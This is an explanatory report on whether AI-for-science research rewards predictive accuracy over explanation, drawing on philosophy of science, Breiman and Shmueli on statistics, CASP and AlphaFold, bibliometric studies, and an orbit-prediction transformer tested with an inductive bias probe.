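# Prediction and explanation in AI for science: which one research rewards, and what would change that

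## What prediction, explanation and understanding mean in science

AI for science is the use of machine learning to predict, design or discover things in the natural sciences and mathematics. A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until its outputs match known answers. Such models now forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins with high accuracy, but often nobody can say why a given answer holds. People disagree about how much that matters. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "prediction", "explanation" and "understanding" name different achievements, and a scientist can have one without the others, as the standard example from astronomy shows.

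In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out three rules for how the planets move. Planets move on ellipses with the Sun at one focus; the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times; and the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun grows as the 3/2 power of the length of its ellipse. With these rules and a few observations, an astronomer can calculate where Mars will be years from now. The rules don't explain what keeps Mars on its ellipse. Astronomy Notes' *Newton's Law of Gravity* describes this as the question Isaac Newton had to answer.

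Newton's answer, published in 1687, was that every body attracts every other with a force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Stony Brook University's *Newtonian Gravity* derives Kepler's third rule from this law in the simplest case, a circular orbit. A planet circling at radius r with period T needs an inward acceleration of 4π²r/T². The Sun's gravity provides an acceleration of GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass and G is a constant of nature. Setting the two equal gives T² = 4π²r³/GM, so T grows as r to the power 3/2, which is Kepler's third rule. Newton's law also covers things that Kepler's rules do not. The Moon's pull raises the tides, as NASA Earth Observatory notes, and putting the Earth's mass and radius into GM/r² gives about 9.8 metres per second squared, the rate at which a dropped stone speeds up. Researchers have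 recently trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on orbits to see whether it learns something like Kepler's rules or something like Newton's law.

A prediction is an answer about a case whose outcome the predictor has not used. A model's predictive accuracy is how closely its outputs match known answers on data outside its training set. The case can be in the past, such as a protein structure that a laboratory measured last year, as long as the structure was not in the model's training data. An explanation is an account of why a phenomenon occurs. It usually cites causes, a governing law, or a mechanism, meaning the parts and interactions in the world that produce the phenomenon. A good explanation can leave a further "why" unanswered, as Newton's did when he gave a law of gravity without a mechanism.

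Understanding is a person's or a community's grasp of an explanation, which they show by using the explanation in new cases. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, stress that people can acquire knowledge by being told, but have to grasp something themselves to understand it. They also distinguish verified findings, which have been checked with accepted methods, from findings that are also understood, which people can explain, defend and contest. They give the example of lithium, which works in trials as a treatment for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still not fully known.

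Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, point out that a framework can explain phenomena without enabling anyone to predict them, and that an idealised model may do neither well and still help people see which causes matter. Galaxy evolution is a good example from astronomy. Astronomers know the forces involved and can run simulations that reproduce what telescopes see, but understanding how galaxies evolve also requires knowing which pathways lead to which structures. Recovering Newton's equations would not add to that understanding.

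### Hempel's model and the flagpole

For a while, the leading philosophical theory held that explanation and prediction have the same structure. This theory was the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" comes from the Greek for law), which Hempel and Oppenheim set out in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). The modern discussion of scientific explanation begins with this model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*.

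On this model an explanation is an argument. Its conclusion describes the event to be explained. Its premises are of two kinds, statements of particular conditions and general laws, and together they must entail the conclusion. Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, whose column dips before it climbs. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that someone has put it in hot water. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand when heated, mercury a good deal more, and that glass conducts heat poorly. It follows that the glass warms and widens first, so the mercury sinks, and that the mercury then warms and overtakes it. Four requirements make such an argument sound:

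- the conclusion follows logically from the premises;
- the premises include general laws, and the derivation really needs them;
- observation or experiment could test the premises;
- the premises are true.

Scientists explain laws the same way. Hempel and Oppenheim's example is Galileo's law of falling bodies, which physicists deduce from Newton's laws plus the Earth's mass and radius.

None of the four requirements refers to time, so Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that the same argument is an explanation if the event has already happened and a prediction if it has not. They also held that an explanation is incomplete if it could not have been used to predict the event. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" is incomplete in this sense, since many tyres burst without the car overturning.

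If they were right, a field that pursued prediction by way of true laws would get explanations as well. (Even then, a neural network would not qualify automatically, because its tuned numbers are not obviously laws.) But their view has a well-known counterexample, which seems to go back to a suggestion by the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole is 10 metres high and the sun stands at 45 degrees. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow's length is the height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, which is 10 metres. This is a respectable explanation of the shadow's length. One can also use the shadow's length, the angle and the same law to deduce that the pole is 10 metres high. The premises are again true and testable, the deduction needs the law, and the conclusion follows. Yet nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height, which was decided by whoever made the pole.

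Intervening shows the difference. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a second lamp leaves the pole unchanged. A table of measurements taken without any intervention does not show this asymmetry. A model trained on a thousand poles and shadows at known sun angles could learn to predict the heights of new poles from their shadows about as accurately as the shadows from the heights.

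Most philosophers repaired the theory by bringing causes back in, though some scientific explanations cite no causes and still run in only one direction. Philosophers still disagree about what determines that direction. *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes* (Elliott and Lange, 2021) responds to James Woodward's proposal that certain patterns of statistical independence determine it. Judging predictive models doesn't require a settled theory of causes, because the flagpole example already shows that an accurate inference from laws and true premises can fail to explain anything.

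### Understanding as something people can do

Hempel regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of science, too subjective for philosophers to study. In 2005 Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a way to make it testable. On their view, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it that is intelligible to them, and a theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) gives the current wording, which adds that the explanation based on the theory must fit the observations and be self-consistent.

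One example is the theory that a gas consists of many small particles bouncing off the walls of its container, that these bounces cause the pressure, and that heating the gas makes the particles move faster. It follows that heating a gas in a sealed, rigid container raises the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often. Squeezing the gas into half the space at the same temperature also raises the pressure, because each particle reaches a wall sooner and so hits the walls more often. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) recounts that De Regt takes the heating case from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Someone who can reason this way passes the test, but having a program that returns the pressure to six digits is not enough, even though its answers are far more precise.

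Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, applied the criterion to AI through a thought experiment about an oracle that correctly predicts every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. They argued that scientists would use the oracle but would still want to know how its predictions come about. They classed AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as such an oracle in 2022, but allowed that it might later help people to understand. Discovering a record-breaking battery material, they argued, would likewise be a breakthrough but not understanding if chemists could not apply the underlying principle to other materials.

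De Regt and colleagues state some of the criterion's limits. Passing the test is sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, and the test suits quantitative theories like those in physics, so other fields may need other tests. The result also depends on the person, since a theory that is intelligible to a trained physicist may be opaque to a biologist. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) raises a different worry, that anyone who reasons so easily about gases must at some point have done the calculations, or at least have the functional relationship in mind. That seems right, but it counts against the view that understanding takes little effort, which de Regt and Dieks need not hold. A more awkward problem is that a computer program calculates in everything it does, so Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, find the words "without performing exact calculations"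 hard to apply directly to an AI system.

*Analogue Quantum Simulation* also describes a case in which physicists found the explanation and the exact number in separate pieces of work. The Ising model is a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, in which neighbours tend to line up. In two dimensions, the grid becomes ordered below a certain temperature. Rudolf Peierls explained why in 1936. Flipping a patch of magnets takes energy in proportion to the length of the patch's boundary, and at low temperature this energy outweighs the many shapes the boundary can take. In one dimension, the boundary is just two points however long the patch is, so the energy stays fixed and the magnets are disordered at any temperature above zero. Peierls's argument does not give the exact temperature at which the two-dimensional grid becomes ordered. Lars Onsager's full solution gave it in 1944, but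 his method arguably gives no insight into how the change comes about.

Hempel and Oppenheim required an explanation's premises to be true, and accepted that if later evidence overturned an account, it had never been a correct explanation. Read strictly, this requirement disqualifies Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein's has replaced. De Regt instead requires fit with the observations, and lets scientists weigh that fit according to context. This report uses De Regt's looser standard because it is more useful here, so Newton's account of the planets counts as an explanation.

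### Explaining a model and explaining the world

When scientists use machine learning, they can try to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs as well as why a phenomenon occurs. It is easy to mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the phenomenon.

In a hypothetical case, engineers train a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using equal numbers of images from two hospitals. The first hospital takes the sickest patients, and 80 per cent of its images show the disease, compared with 10 per cent at the second. Each hospital's scanner prints a different mark in the corner of the image. A network that used only this mark, and classified every image from the first hospital as ill and every image from the second as healthy, would be right 85 per cent of the time. It would be just as accurate on new images from the same two hospitals, so an ordinary test would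 not reveal that it was relying on the mark.

Suppose the engineers now investigate using feature attribution, a method that assigns each input a share of the credit for a model's output. Nearly all the credit goes to the corner of the image, and when the engineers swap the marks, the network's answers flip. They have correctly explained the model and supported the explanation with an experiment, but they have learned nothing about pneumonia, because the network contained no information about it. The explanation is still useful because it warns them that the network will fail at a third hospital where everyone goes through the same scanner.

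Conversely, a phenomenon can be well explained even if the model that predicts it is opaque. Physicists often train a network to imitate a slow simulation and get its results faster. The network may be opaque, but the phenomenon is well explained because the physicists built the original simulation from known theory.

The confusion is made worse by vocabulary, since many people use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish the two in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*. Interpretability concerns a model's structure and how it reaches its output, while explainability concerns whether one can connect that structure and process to existing knowledge of the subject. They consider interpretability without explainability relatively common. For example, a physicist may be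 able to inspect the features that an image-processing network has learned without knowing what they correspond to physically. The distinction is a good one, but defining explainability in terms of existing knowledge suits a model that has relearned known physics better than one that has found something new.

From here on, "explaining the model" means saying how a trained model reaches its outputs, and "explanation" by itself means an account of why something in the world happens. "Interpretability" and "explainability" appear only where an author under discussion uses them.

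What researchers optimise, report and reward is evidence of whether AI for science favours prediction over explanation, so we can study the question without guessing at what scientists privately care about. Researchers optimise the quantity that training pushes up or down and the score they use to choose between models. They report what they measured and what they claim to have found. The rewards are publication, money, prizes and a high place on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule for comparing models. These three can differ. For example, a team can tune its model for accuracy alone, fill half the paper with pictures of which inputs the model weights most heavily, and win its next grant because of either the accuracy or the pictures.

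## Why accuracy becomes the target, and how common that is

Suppose a team has two models of how strongly drugs bind to a protein. One is a short equation that any chemist can read, and it gets 91 per cent of the test cases right. The other is a large neural network that gets 92 per cent right but that nobody can read. A team that chooses by score keeps the network, even if nobody on the team dislikes explanations. If people make the same kind of choice at every stage, from training models to awarding prizes, they will keep explanations only where doing so doesn't lower the score.

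### From the training loss to the prize

Selection for accuracy starts in training, which adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the known answers. In AlphaFold, the main part of the loss grows with the distance between where the network places the atoms and where experimenters found them. Training keeps adjustments that reduce this distance, regardless of why they work.

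A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a large network can memorise them. Engineers therefore set some examples aside, try many versions of the model, and keep the one that does best on these unseen examples. This held-out test catches memorising, but it misses a model that relies on a quirk shared by the training and test examples, like the scanner mark in the pneumonia case.

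A public benchmark compares research groups in the way a held-out test compares versions of one model. The best-known benchmark in AI for science is CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, a contest held every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have worked out a protein's structure but not yet released it give the organisers the protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make up its chain. The competing groups submit predicted structures, and assessors compare these with the experimental one. The groups cannot have trained on the experimental structure because it is not yet public when they make their predictions.

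CASP's best-known score is the global distance test, or GDT_TS. The assessors' software lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and finds the percentage of amino acids whose central carbon atom lies within a given distance of its true position. It does this for four distances, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), each time looking for the overlay that fits the most amino acids. The score is the average:

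GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 40 per cent of a protein's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 70 per cent within 2, 90 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 75. Using several distances means that one badly placed loop at the end of a chain does not ruin an otherwise good prediction. To rank the groups, the assessors calculate how many standard deviations each group's score is above the average for each protein, then add up these figures across the proteins in the contest.

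This formula takes only positions as input. One group might simulate the forces between atoms, another might adapt the structure of a related protein, and a third might use a neural network, but they get the same score if they submit the same coordinates. Groups also describe their methods to the organisers, but a good explanation of why the protein folds as it does earns no points.

AlphaFold's second version won the 2020 contest by a wide margin. The abstract of the AlphaFold paper, which Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024) reproduce in *Bridging AI and Science*, reports accuracy competitive with experiment in most cases and far better than that of other methods. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "for protein structure prediction". The ranking also matters for products, because a drug company that needs the shape of a protein quickly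 wants the program most likely to get it right.

The contest also affected which question people worked on. AlphaFold's abstract describes its task as the structure-prediction component of the protein folding problem. Biologists also want to know which forces hold a protein in its shape and by what route the chain gets there so quickly, and neither of these questions comes with a score as convenient as GDT_TS. (How much of the physics of folding AlphaFold learned is still in dispute.)

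Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, describe a conflict between AI success, which means accuracy and performance that improves with scale, and scientific success, which means knowing why a prediction works, which variables matter and how far the finding generalises. For example, a model that predicts a drug's toxicity without identifying the biochemical pathway behind it may succeed as AI but fail as a scientific tool if chemists cannot use it to design a safer drug or understand an unexpected failure. Some of this conflict follows from defining scientific discovery as producing new explanatory understanding, as they do, but the difference also matters in practice. They describe a biologist who wants to know which amino acid interactions keep a protein stable, in order to choose mutations, working with a machine-learning researcher who wants the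 best benchmark score.

Channing and Ghosh also praise CASP. They think its most important contribution to AlphaFold was a clearly stated problem with consistent evaluation, which drew a whole community to the same bottleneck. The benefit and the drawback of CASP both come from its use of a single agreed number. That number lets groups who have never met compete, compare methods and build on whichever works best. Explanations had no such number, so nobody could organise a contest for them on the same terms.

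The selection can begin before anyone trains a model. Channing and Ghosh list large, systematically generated datasets and clearly defined evaluation metrics among the features that make a scientific problem suitable for AI. A researcher who follows this sensible advice will pick problems in which accuracy is easy to measure.

Scientific knowledge can still help a team that is competing on accuracy. AlphaFold's designers built physical and biological knowledge about proteins into the network, according to the paper's abstract, but they had reason to include it only as far as it improved the predictions. A predicted structure can help biologists explain what a protein does, but working out that explanation is separate work.

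### Why the best predictor need not be the true model

All this would matter much less if the most accurate model were always the true one. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman came close to arguing that it is. He pictured nature as a black box that takes in input variables and produces responses. Statisticians want to predict the responses and to learn how nature connects them to the inputs.

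Breiman described two cultures in statistics, which differ in how they treat the process that links inputs to responses. In the data-modelling culture, statisticians assume a formula for this process, such as a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, estimate the weights, and interpret them as facts about nature. In the algorithmic culture, statisticians treat the process as unknown, look for any function that predicts the responses, and judge the function by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the data-modelling culture and 2 per cent to the algorithmic culture.

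Breiman had joined the 2 per cent while working as a consultant. One project, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, was to use a compound's mass spectrum, a chart of the weights of its fragments, to predict whether the compound contained chlorine. The agency tested thousands of compounds a year and had too few chemists to read all the spectra. Breiman had 30,000 compounds of known structure and used 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Standard statistical methods worked poorly on spectra of varying length. A decision tree, built by selecting from 1,500 yes-or-no questions about the spectrum, correctly classified 95 per cent of the compounds with chlorine and 95 per cent of those without. When Breiman described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what the model for the data was.

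Breiman objected to data models largely because they produce bad explanations. If a formula imitates nature poorly, conclusions drawn from its weights describe the formula rather than nature. He gives the example of a study of whether a university paid women less, which modeled salary as a weighted sum of gender and 25 other variables for academic performance. The weight on gender passed the usual significance test, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had checked whether salaries followed such a formula. The standard checks might not have revealed a poor fit. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs and a known departure from a straight-line relationship, the usual tests detected the departure only when it was extreme. Two statisticians could therefore fit different formulas to the same data, pass every test, and reach different conclusions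 about the mechanism.

Breiman was right that predicting new cases is a much harder test to pass by accident. A model that predicts badly is wrong or missing something. But predicting well is weaker evidence that a model explains anything. A model could use a flagpole's shadow to predict its height and do well on Breiman's criterion, though the shadow doesn't explain the height. Breiman also conceded that the mechanisms inside the algorithmic models were hard to understand, and *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled* (2020) quotes his verdict that "on interpretability, they rate an F." The same paper notes that the statisticians David Cox and Emanuel Parzen objected at the time that methods without an explicit model of how the data arose are less useful for scientific investigation. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal inference, recalls in *Causally Colored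 Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that he also thought Breiman put too much weight on prediction.

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives the mathematical reason why accuracy and truth can come apart. When a model predicts a new case, its expected squared error is the sum of three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Noise is the variation that would remain even if the model were perfect. Bias is the error from using the wrong formula. Estimation variance is the error from estimating the formula's weights from a limited sample, since a different sample would have given somewhat different weights. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while someone who wants to predict cares only about the total error and will accept some bias if that reduces the variance by more.

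A small example shows how this can favour leaving out a real cause. Suppose a crop's yield Y depends on rainfall R and on magnesium in the soil M:

Y = aR + bM + ε

Here ε is random noise with variance σ². An agronomist has measurements from n fields. Rainfall and magnesium are uncorrelated in these measurements, and each has mean zero and variance one. The agronomist can fit the true formula, which includes both causes, or a false one that includes only rainfall.

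With both causes there is no bias. The agronomist has to estimate two weights, and each adds σ²/n to the expected error, which comes to σ² + 2σ²/n. With rainfall alone there is only one weight to estimate, but the model misses the contribution of magnesium, whose square averages b². The expected error is now σ² + b² + σ²/n. Taking one total from the other, the false formula predicts better whenever

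b² < σ²/n

Let σ be 2, n be 50 and b be 0.2. Leaving magnesium out adds 0.04 to the expected error through bias and removes 0.08 through variance, so the expected error is 4.12 without magnesium and 4.16 with it. But the agronomist who picked the more accurate model would not know that raising magnesium by one standard deviation raises the yield by 0.2 on average.

The difference in error is only about 1 per cent, and it appears only when the sample is small. At 100 fields the two formulas tie, and with more fields the true one predicts better, so it would be a mistake to treat this calculation as the main reason that models trained on millions of examples miss causes.

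When the inputs are correlated, the false formula keeps predicting better in larger samples. If rainfall and magnesium have a correlation of ρ, the condition becomes b²(1 − ρ²) < σ²/n, because rainfall now carries much of the information about magnesium. With a correlation of 0.9, the false formula predicts better in any sample of up to 526 fields. But if the true effect of rainfall is 0.5, the formula with rainfall alone will put it at 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, because the estimate includes part of the effect of the magnesium that tends to come with rainfall. Adding more fields doesn't remove this error. It does no harm to predictions for similar fields, but a farmer who irrigates adds water without magnesium, and will see less benefit than the formula predicts.

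More data doesn't remove the other differences between prediction and explanation either. A predictive model can use any variable that correlates with the outcome, whether or not it is a cause. In Shmueli's example of online auctions, an economist who wants to know what drives the final price leaves out the number of bidders, because bidders and price influence each other and the model could not separate the two effects. A forecaster halfway through an auction includes the number of bidders so far, because it is available and improves the forecast.

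Something similar can happen when an AI agent is looking for the law itself. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) tested an agent in simulated worlds, most of them altered versions of familiar physical systems. In one altered pendulum, the true law was nonlinear. The agent proposed a linear law, in which the pull back towards the centre is proportional to the angle, and its normalised prediction errors were only 0.0016 and 0.0068 on the test's two measures. Judged by those errors alone, the agent would have appeared to have found the law. Over the 20 altered worlds that the evaluators could grade, it predicted well in 8 and recovered the mechanism in 5. In some trials it found the mechanism but predicted badly, possibly because small errors in its numbers built up over many orbits. The researchers had attempted only 23 of 60 planned conditions, so these counts illustrate the problem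 but are weak evidence of how often it occurs.

Shmueli concludes that explanatory power and predictive accuracy are two separate dimensions, and that every model has some of each. For example, sailors navigated by Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong. Accuracy can still help people who want explanations. If a flexible model predicts far better than the best current theory, scientists know the data contain a pattern that the theory misses. If the two predict equally well, a better theory may have little to add.

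### How much of the research puts accuracy first

So there is a mechanism that favours accuracy, and a mathematical reason why accuracy does not guarantee a true model. Neither shows how much of AI for science works this way. The counts that seem to show that most of it does, as people often claim, measure other things.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, report that 4.9 per cent of papers use explainable AI for scientific discovery, meaning that researchers train a model on data about a phenomenon and then explain the model's predictions to get hypotheses about the phenomenon itself. Because of how they searched for papers, this figure does not mean that 95 per cent of AI for science ignores explanation.

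Rawal and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, for titles, abstracts and keywords that contained one of three terms: "explainable artificial intelligence", "interpretable machine learning" or "SHAP" (a popular feature-attribution method). The text also had to name a field such as physics, chemistry, medicine or social science, or contain the phrase "scientific discovery". The search returned 1,151 papers. The researchers used a language model to screen the abstracts, which left 111 papers that seemed to use explanations to form new hypotheses. They checked these by hand and accepted 56, or 4.9 per cent of the 1,151. Of the 56, 39 used SHAP.

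All 1,151 papers in the denominator therefore mentioned an explanation method. They would not normally include a paper that trains a protein model and reports only its accuracy, or one that finds a formula for its data by some other route and never uses the three search terms. The figure is a rough lower limit on the share of papers mentioning these methods that use them to learn about the world, not the share of all AI-for-science papers that seek explanations. Many of the other papers that mention the methods may use them only to explain their models.

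Even for that narrower purpose, the number is imprecise. Rawal and colleagues call it a lower bound because the language model may have rejected papers that belonged. They say the true figure could be as high as 49 per cent if the filter wrongly rejected papers at the same rate as it wrongly accepted them, which was 55 in 111. The two rates need not match, and checking a hundred of the rejected papers by hand would have narrowed the range a good deal. But they wanted to show that a significant amount of research gets its hypotheses from methods like SHAP, not to measure the field, and 39 papers is decent evidence that the practice exists.

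*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of AI in science, and *Nature* later accepted a version with data up to 2025. It covers 41,298,433 papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent. This average over 45 years understates how common AI has become, since the share grew about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology over the period.

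Hao and colleagues then measured how widely the papers range. They used another language model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists, and compared how far batches of papers spread out. Batches of AI papers spread out 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers. Papers that cite the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many groups work on one popular result without engaging with one another's work. The clustering of AI in some topics was related to the amount of available data, but had almost nothing to do with a topic's popularity, earlier impact or priority for funders.

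Hao and colleagues worry that AI is drawing scientists towards areas with plenty of data and away from foundational questions, such as the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce. This fits the account of selection by accuracy, because a held-out test also needs plenty of data. But their study doesn't test that account, because it sorted papers by whether they used AI, and scientists can study a narrow set of topics to explain them as easily as to predict them. One of the most common AI methods in their collection, principal component analysis, summarises data with fewer variables and doesn't predict anything by itself.

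The same limit applies to Hao and colleagues' findings on rewards. AI papers get almost twice as many citations a year as other papers. Scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, receive nearly five times as many citations, and lead their first project 1.37 years earlier. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish that AI causes these advantages. Even if it does, these are rewards for using AI, and an AI paper that explains something may well get more citations than one that only predicts.

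A direct count would take a sample of AI-for-science papers and record what each one set out to do and which result it presented as its main achievement. *Bridging AI and Science* collected papers that could have supported a similar count. It gathered 162,656 papers published between 2014 and 2024 in five leading science journals and seven AI conferences, and used a language model to find 7,542 that applied an AI method to a scientific problem. It recorded the problem, the method and how the method was used in each, but did not sort the papers by aim or metric because it was looking for problems that AI researchers had neglected. Until someone does that sorting, it is a reasonable guess that most AI for science favours accuracy, but these studies don't support a percentage.

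Records of how scientists use chatbots are sorted by task, which doesn't show whether a scientist is trying to predict something or explain it. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions by field and research task. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages. A scientist who asks for a summary of twenty papers, for example, may have either aim.

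*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the aims of scientists with those of benchmark designers. It reports that 70.2 per cent of a random sample of papers published in high-impact natural-science journals between 2021 and 2025 presented a mechanism as part of their contribution. It also compares 13 earlier benchmarks for AI systems that do scientific work. Three of these test whether the system can propose a mechanism, two do so in part, and eight do not. On these figures, scientists publish mechanisms far more often than benchmark designers ask AI systems for them.

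This evidence is suggestive but has some weak points. Xie, Long and colleagues were arguing for their own new benchmark, and they do not say in the text how many papers they sampled. The 13 benchmarks are for language models and AI agents, so they do not include contests like CASP. One of the three counted as testing mechanisms, LLM-SRBench, requires the system to recover equations, although they argue in the same paper that finding an equation does not show how a phenomenon comes about. Kepler's rules would pass such a test. If LLM-SRBench were reclassified, two of the 13 would count as testing mechanisms.

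### Fields and groups that put explanation first

Outside machine learning, large parts of science have favoured explanation over prediction. Shmueli reported in 2010 that researchers in economics, psychology, education and environmental science used statistical models almost exclusively for causal explanation. Researchers in bioinformatics and language processing focused on prediction, and the emphasis in epidemiology was mixed. In information systems, the study of how organisations use computing, Shmueli and Otto Koppius reviewed 1,072 papers published in the two leading journals between 1990 and 2006. Only 52 made predictive claims based on data, and only seven of those tested the predictions properly.

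That habit also causes problems. Shmueli found papers in ecology, economics and epidemiology that claimed predictive power for a model because it fitted the data it was built on, a mistake that held-out tests are meant to catch. In finance, academics relied for years on models that fitted past markets well but performed very poorly in practice. A field that never tests predictions on new data can keep a false explanation for a long time, as Breiman also complained.

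Since then, the two cultures have partly mixed, though people disagree about how much. *Breiman's "Two Cultures" Revisited and Reconciled* describes a division that has grown steadily, especially since deep learning took off. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) argues that Breiman's essay has become less relevant because the field took its advice, and points out that work on explainability and causality is now common at the main machine-learning conferences. Both can be true, since a conference can have many papers on causality and still have far more on accuracy.

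*Statistical modeling: the three cultures* (2020) goes further and describes a hybrid culture in which prediction and causal analysis support each other. One of its practices is to use machine learning inside a causal study. To find out from hospital records whether a drug works, a statistician has to account for doctors giving it to some kinds of patient more than others. A flexible model can predict from a patient's record who is likely to get the drug, and the statistician then estimates the drug's effect by comparing treated and untreated patients who were equally likely to get it. This works even if nobody understands the predictive model, provided that the records contain whatever influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery.

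Some researchers in AI for science train a model mainly to get hypotheses from it, as in the 56 papers that Rawal and colleagues accepted. Benchmark designers have also started to test mechanisms. Xie, Long and colleagues credit three earlier benchmarks with doing this, all from 2025 or 2026: LLM-SRBench, EurekaBench and MechBench.

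## Predicting orbits without finding the law of gravity

If nobody knows the mechanism behind some data, it is hard to check whether an accurate model has found it. Orbits make a good test case because physicists have known the law behind them since 1687. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict planets' future positions, then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity. Its predictions were extremely accurate, but their tests indicated that it had not learned the law.

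Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. The simulations included the star's pull on each planet but not the planets' pull on each other. For each system, they recorded the positions at regular intervals, either a week or six months apart. A transformer works on tokens, which are items from a fixed list, so they divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins to serve as tokens. Each axis ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). This gave 20 billion tokens of training data for a network with 109 million adjustable numbers, which was trained only to predict what came next in each sequence.

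On solar systems outside the training set, the network's R², the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for, was above 0.9999. One step ahead, the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller. The network would rank very highly on a benchmark for predicting orbits.

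### The inductive bias probe

The network could predict the next position accurately by continuing an ellipse or by calculating the star's pull, so its accuracy doesn't show which method it uses. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how the network learns something new from a few examples. A few examples fit many patterns, and a system's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to assume. A physicist who saw a few values of an unfamiliar quantity in a solar system would probably guess that it depends on the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies. These make up the state of the system, which in Newton's mechanics determines everything that happens next.

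In their method, the inductive bias probe, the researchers first propose what the state is. They then make up many small datasets in which the answer depends only on that state, and fine-tune (train a little further) a fresh copy of the network on each one. Finally, they compare the copies' answers on other inputs instead of marking them right or wrong, because many functions of the state would fit so few examples. A network that relies on the state should treat two inputs in the same state alike, and should usually be able to treat inputs in different states differently.

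When there are only a few possible states and every answer is 0 or 1, two scores measure this:

R-IB = share of cases where m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − share of cases where m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

Here φ(x) is the state that input x leads to, and m(x) is the answer from a fine-tuned copy. The shares are averaged over pairs of inputs and over all the small datasets. R-IB measures how often inputs that lead to the same state get the same answer, and D-IB measures how often inputs that lead to different states get different answers.

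Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and the network reads a list of its moves. "Right" and "right, right, left" both leave the counter at position 2, while "right, right" leaves it at position 3. Four small datasets label positions 2 and 3 in the four possible ways: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1. The table shows how three imaginary networks answer after fine-tuning on each dataset.

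| Network | "Right" | "Right, right, left" | "Right, right" | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uses only the last move | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network that uses only the last move gives the two routes to position 2 the same answer in two of the four datasets, so its R-IB is 0.5. Its answers for different positions differ in two of eight comparisons, so its D-IB is 0.25. The network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB, so the probe needs both scores. Even the network that tracks the position gets a D-IB of only 0.5, because random labels give two positions the same answer half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

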